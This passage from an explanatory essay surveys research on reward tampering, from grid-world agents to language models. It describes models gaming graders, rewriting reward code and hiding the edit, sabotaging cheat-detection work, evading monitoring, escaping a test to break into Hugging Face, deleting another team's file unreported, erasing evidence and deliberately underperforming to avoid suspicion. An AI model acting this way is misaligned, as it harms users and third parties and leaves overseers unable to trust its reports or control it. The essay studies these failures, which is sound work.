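| Approval of the action it took | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |

The agent with the secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. The penalty probably failed because it was delivered through the same blocks, so the agent could hide it by moving them. With a secure reward and the same penalty, the agent tampered in only 2% of episodes.

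The agents in the last row choose two actions independently at each step. They carry out one and receive approval for the other. Suppose gathering apples deserves approval of 1 and moving the blocks deserves 0, but moving them adds 10 to whatever approval the agent reads next. The agent chooses each action half the time:

- If approval is for the action it took, gathering brings 1 and moving the blocks brings 10.
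- If approval is for the separate action, the extra 10 appears half the time in either case. Gathering averages 6 and moving the blocks averages 5.

Training then favours gathering, even if the person giving approval never notices the tampering. This works if moving the blocks inflates approval equally for every action. It also requires a person or model that can judge in advance how good an action would be. The experimenters used a network that had already learned the task from a secure reward, but nobody would have such a network for a new task.

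### Satisfied without finishing the task

In the maze with the blue tile, the tomato grid and the world of blocks, agents could get more reward by tampering than by doing the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested agents for which tampering gave less reward than the task did. These agents have needs that build up, and they get reward for relieving them, much as in the drive-reduction theory that Olds's rats helped to discredit. Some researchers have hoped that such rewards would be safer, because there is only so much need to relieve.

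In the first task, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns a reward of about 0.98 for reaching the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, and less for taking longer. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time.

The agent's total drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, which is 0.75 at the start. Its extra reward at each step is the fall in drive. If the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.40, up to 0.50 and down to 0.10, the rewards are 0.35, −0.10 and 0.40. They add up to 0.65, the starting drive minus the final one. Because the drive can't fall below zero, the agent can never collect more than 0.75 in total this way.

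Metoyer then gave some agents a button that sets all three needs to zero. Everitt and colleagues would describe pressing it as tampering with an input to the reward function. An agent that presses the button but never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that included one or two button presses, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46. A perfect reward maximiser would therefore tamper a little and then finish the task.

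The trained agents did much worse. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and repeated each run with different random starting points. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents learned the task without the button, compared with 2 of 80 with it. In a second task with a key, a locked door and a ball, all 20 agents succeeded without the button and none of the 20 succeeded with it.

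In DoorKey, the agents with the button collected 93–96% of the maximum relief, but less than half of what the best routes would have yielded. Their actions were close to random, unlike those of rats pressing a lever as fast as they could. They pressed the button on 6–27% of steps, where chance alone would give 14%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer therefore thinks it is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

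Metoyer suggests an explanation. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which may be enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the relief. Training then has little to improve except the timing of the presses, and the rare reward for reaching the goal gets lost among many small ones. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, but few learned from it. The explanation fits the results, though Metoyer hasn't tested it.

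Charging for each press restored the task:

| Cost of a press | Agents that learned DoorKey |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, pressing at random would lose an agent about 9 per episode and bring at most 0.75 of relief. Metoyer had nevertheless predicted that only three agents would learn with this penalty. The agents could not tamper with it, unlike the penalty in the world of blocks.

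In the same setting without the button, all 20 agents with needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the reward for reaching the goal. With the button, only one of the 20 agents with needs learned it, so a reward that the agents could give themselves was worse than no extra reward.

Some agents without the button kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to grasp. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because they actually picked up the key. It also earned them low reward, since their other needs went unmet. When needs grew fairly fast, 18 of 20 agents did this in DoorKey, but none kept it up in the second task.

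Metoyer tried only one learning method, with nearly the same settings throughout, and the button was always one move away. A method that explores differently might do better. The best routes also came from a search of the whole layout, while the agents saw only a small area in front of them. Even so, the result is a serious problem for any argument that an agent won't settle for tampering when a better plan exists, because the trained agent may never learn that plan.

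### How easily agents find the route

All of these agents except the AIXI-like ones, which started with a model of the blue tile, had to discover tampering by doing it. The experimenters made this easy, much as Olds and Milner gave their rats a very large lever. The bucket filled a single cell, the agent could walk to the blocks, and the button was one of seven possible actions.

Kumar and colleagues discuss when accidents like this would be likely outside a simulation. One factor is how much a single action can do. A robot that controls each joint separately is unlikely to tamper by chance, but one instruction from a program that directs other skilled programs might start a long sequence of tampering. Another factor is whether the task involves the same things as the feedback. An assistant that talks to its supervisor all day has many more chances to influence the supervisor's ratings than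 a robot that stacks boxes.

A more capable system may not need to discover reward tampering by accident, because it may be able to work out where its rewards come from, which none of these small agents could have done. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that never tampered in training could later realize that its rewards had come through a particular mechanism, and that controlling the mechanism would bring more.

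Planning further ahead made the AIXI-like agents more likely to tamper, but a short horizon does not reliably prevent it. One agent in the world of blocks chose each action only for its immediate effect on the feedback. It collected apples until it happened to be next to a block, then picked the block up. An agent that copied demonstrations left the blocks alone, so the kind of feedback also mattered.

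### Which predictions can these agents test?

Many agents in these experiments took over their reward channel once they found it, and then neglected their task. But the experimenters had put the channel within reach, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent would create its own route to it.

These experiments are a weaker test of whether an agent becomes passive once it can reach its reward. The agent on the blue tile did stop pursuing anything else, as theory predicts when nothing can interrupt the reward. But Metoyer's agents, though useless, kept moving almost at random.

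None of the experiments fairly tests whether an agent with goals about the world would refuse to tamper. The agent that copied demonstrations left the blocks alone, but it was not trying to get apples and had not rejected tampering as a bad way to get them. To refuse in Omohundro's sense, an agent would have to predict the effects of tampering and judge them by its goal.

We also can't tell from these agents whether a machine would defend its reward against people, because their worlds contain no people who could take it away. The closest case is another grid from Leike and colleagues, where one cell in a corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A button disables the cell, but reaching it requires a detour. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. However, A2C was only clearing its path to an ordinary reward, and nothing in the grid represented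 a person who wanted it to stop.

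## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning seek reward?

AI companies now train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that a grader can score automatically. For example, a model writes code, and the grader runs tests on it and turns the results into a reward. Some graders are language models that rate answers.

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader tries the program on three of them. A model could go wrong in several ways:

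- It could exploit the grader by writing a program that contains the right answers for those three lists and can't sort any others.
- It could alter the grader or the score, for example by editing the tests so that every program passes.
- It could seek reward by working out what the grader will reward and doing that, whatever the user wants.

A model can exploit a weak grader, alter its own score or seek reward, and each can occur without the others. A model may cheat out of habit without seeking reward, and a reward-seeking model may write an honest sorting program because that is the surest way to pass. Exploiting a weak grader has little in common with the rat experiments. Altering the score is closer to the electrode's direct stimulation of the brain, while seeking reward is closer to the rat pressing a lever to get that stimulation.

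### Models that graded themselves

The self-grading experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models did single-digit arithmetic, classified film reviews as positive or not, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model's reward was the grade, from 0 to 1, that it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from comparing its answer with a reference answer.

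The models overrated their own summaries in both conditions. Their average grade was about 0.92 above the measured quality when the grade set the reward, and about 0.55 above it when it didn't. The 0.55 is hard to interpret because the experimenters measured quality by how closely the wording matched a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The difference between the conditions is more reliable because both used the same measure.

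The models inflated their grades much less for film reviews, by about 0.20. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while overrating itself, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades.

These models did control their own reward, but they didn't have to discover how to control it, because the experimenters asked them for a grade in every round. Plain reinforcement could explain the inflated grades just as well as reward-seeking could.

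### Rewriting the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model would game its reward in ways it had not learned in training. They trained it on a series of tasks that were easy to game. An early task rewarded the model for agreeing with the user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for marking an unfinished checklist as complete. After this training, they gave the model access for the first time to the code that calculated its reward.

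The model rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not trained on the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

This was reward tampering, and unlike most of the small agents in mazes and grids, the model had not learned it by tampering accidentally during training. But the tampering was rare, and the experimenters had given the model access to the reward code. The motive is also unclear, because a model that has learned to falsify a checklist might treat the reward code as another record to falsify.

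### Cheating without lessons in cheating

By 2025, models that companies had trained for ordinary use were cheating too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at a broad set of software tasks, but in 30.4% of its attempts at a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR suspected that the rate was higher in the research tasks because the model could see how they were scored. METR also described one case of cheating to o3 and asked ten times whether this was what the user wanted. The model answered no every time, so the cheating was not a simple misunderstanding.

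*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports a separate test of five models in four scenarios, including a chess game and a research task. Again, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude 3.7 cheated more than both the older Claude 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4, so cheating did not steadily rise or fall with newer Claude models.

### How often current models cheat

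The latest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
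|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than wireheading. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. The agent did free up space, and it did so without tampering with its reward channel.

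In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates of cheating by AI models in cybersecurity tests. A model has to find a hidden piece of text, and AISI counts it as cheating if the model goes outside set limits or does something the rules forbid. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, across 475 runs per model. When asked afterwards, most of the models would not admit to doing anything wrong. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that found the cheating may have missed some.

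The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that common methods of cheating included searching online for solutions and attacking systems outside the test. AISI concluded that the rate of cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model, not just on how capable the model is. Gray Swan's results fit this, since its seven best scores all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also among the most capable.

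A model can cheat in serious ways without tampering with its score. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This is more like stealing the answers to an exam than like a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain.

### When cheating spreads

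In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in training could make a model misbehave much more widely. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about hiding its true aims in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

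The effect depended on what the training instructions said about cheating. When they said it was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Strict instructions not to cheat made the wider misbehaviour worse in models that learned to cheat anyway. People similarly treat bluffing as fair in poker but as lying elsewhere. The reward for cheating was the same in each case, so an increasing tendency to seek reward can't be the whole explanation.

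In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. The training made the models cheat more often or less often, depending on the documents. This supports Turner's suggestion that a model may imitate descriptions of similar machines in its training data.

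Anthropic's later experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), produced a model more like the rat. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 tasks from the company's real training that they knew were easy to cheat on. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid monitoring. The researchers call it a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", meaning it pursued reward for the task it was working on.

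The researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward after the task ended. A model that seeks reward only within the current task might disable a monitor to pass a test, but it has no reason to prevent people from changing its reward later. The model was deliberately trained on tasks known to be flawed, so it shows what such training can do, not how released models usually behave.

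### Thinking about the grader

Most of these models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search it for mentions of graders and reward. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks such reasoning through part of o3's training, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the situation the model has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player might search a room because they assume the game master had a reason to describe it.

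Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both ability and behaviour. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred in tests where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed must exist. In one test, where it had to submit the same answers to two different readers, it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

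In another test, the researchers told the model that a high score on a quiz would prevent its release. Over training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated. This reasoning did not increase when they instead said that a low score would prevent its release. The difference suggests that the reasoning became common where it was useful and was not just a verbal habit.

Safety training changed the reasoning unevenly:

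| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the test with falsified records, bad behaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had kept thinking about the grader without writing it down. In the quiz, by contrast, bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

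A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval, just as a student who asks whether something will be on the exam may love the subject. The researchers write that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found it alongside both good and bad behaviour.

A model's written reasoning also omits some of what the model represents internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews evidence from inside Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation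 was helping it earn reward. This is stronger evidence than written reasoning, which may not drive a model's actions.

Another case in the same review doesn't fit simple reward maximisation. An early version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its choice seems to have depended on how the work would look to a checker, even if that meant a lower score.

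### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that seeks to help its user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader by writing thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, and training the models on them.

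One copy of a model was given documents describing a grader that prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users who prefer a longer way. A second copy was given documents with these preferences reversed. Neither style is better. If the first copy writes more compact lists than the second, it is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy had a description of such behavior to imitate.

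The researchers first tried describing only the grader's preference. That didn't work, because a helpful model might reasonably assume that users share it. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences rules out this explanation.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. But in three of four tests, the model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training. They may be right, but the result means changes in the measurement are more trustworthy than any single value.

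Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained to pass coding tests by any means, and that had learned to edit the tests. On short tasks, switching the grader's preference moved the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an average of 33 percentage points towards the preferred style, and moved Redwood's version 86 points. The same training had a smaller effect on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, raising the shift from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

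Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions of o3 saved at different stages of training, all before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The most important result came from a test of honesty in which a model could finish a coding task only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. Some copies of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

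| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise nearly 90% of the time before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewards finishing didn't cause its dishonesty. But it became mostly honest after reading that the grader rewards honesty, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In a test of whether the model would falsify reports, the choice of documents also made a large difference for the late version and a small one for the early version.

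This is the best available evidence that training on reward can make a language model seek reward. It comes from one training run, and the company's safety training came afterwards, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. The researchers examined several other explanations for the increase, including that later versions were better at remembering the documents, and found that none accounted for it.

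Siding with a grader is different from wanting the reward number. A model that writes compact lists to please the grader still earns its reward by producing work that the grader scores highly. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include models that want approval from any overseer, even if only as a means to something else. Their experiment doesn't show that the late version of o3 would overwrite its score if it could.

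### Habit, task or reward?

Some of the cheating may be habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that the annoying habits of current models, such as making unfinished work look successful, are mostly reflexes. A user can explain to Claude Opus that this isn't wanted, and Claude will agree and then do it again. If the model were trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, the explanation should have changed its behavior. A model that always pursued reward would also be much less useful in daily work than current models, because it would keep trying strategies that only work in training.

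One of Højmark's co-authors replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The essay's author accepts this, and argues that models do so in some situations and act from habit in others. That seems right. The promise-breaking experiment is hard to explain by habit, because the same late version of o3 behaved in opposite ways depending on what it had read. But the experiment doesn't show that the same motive explains a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations with users.

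Models may instead seek to finish the task as the test defines it, much as some teachers teach to the test without caring about the pay that depends on it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) changed the instructions for 23 cybersecurity tasks to try to stop 22 models from cheating. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts without a warning, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. A fixed habit should have been harder to change with instructions. Some models that kept cheating also searched the web less and probed the test's own computers more, which suggests that they were pursuing a goal by whatever means remained.

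However, the warning both told the models what the tester wanted and said that cheating would no longer earn a pass, so a model that cares about instructions, passing or reward would have had a reason to stop. None of these motives easily explains why four of the models cheated more after warnings. The warning may have given them the idea of cheating.

A low rate of cheating is just as ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in only 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, perhaps because it respects what users want, but a reward-seeking model that recognised a test for cheating would also behave well. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that.

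Telling these motives apart would take something like the experiment suggested earlier for Olds's rats, in which the current becomes worthless while the rat is away from the maze. Researchers would teach a model, outside the test itself, that its situation had changed, then see what it does:

| What the model now believes | Habit | Wants to pass the task | Wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual shortcut no longer passes the tests | Uses it anyway | Stops using it | Stops using it |
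| The tests still run, but reward now depends on tidy code | Uses the shortcut | Passes the tests | Writes tidy code |
| An unfamiliar action gives full reward and leaves the task undone | Ignores it | Does the task | Takes the action |

Højmark and colleagues have done part of this. They changed what models believed the grader rewards, and the late version of o3 changed its behavior to match. But the grader's preferences also define what it means to pass, so the result doesn't distinguish seeking to pass from seeking reward. The test in the last row would distinguish them, and it is close to what Turner says would prove him wrong. The action in that test has to be unfamiliar, because a model that had often been rewarded for it might repeat it out of habit.

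The change in a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers must also come through training or something equally convincing. When researchers state the grader's preference in the task, models sometimes treat it as a trap. GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test, and wrote the code the way the user wanted. Teaching models the grader's preference through documents partly avoids this problem, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it will keep working on models that can notice when someone has changed their beliefs.

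### What nobody has reported

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a language model that gave up all other activity to keep raising its own reward. Several cases come close in one respect:

- Llama 3.1 mostly abandoned its summaries once its own grades paid, but it was a small model in an experiment that rewarded nothing else.
- Anthropic's deliberately misaligned model tampered with its reward, but only while working on a task and for reward on that task.
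- Agents in METR's 2026 report on risks inside AI companies ignored instructions and hid what they had done. According to Futurism, one OpenAI model added code to erase the evidence that it had not used the required software. It was still trying to complete its assignment.

The absence of such a case is only limited evidence that language models don't seek reward. Most receive no reward signal while they work, so they have nothing like the rat's lever to keep pressing. Developers would also probably stop a training run if the model quit doing its tasks, and they might never publish what happened.
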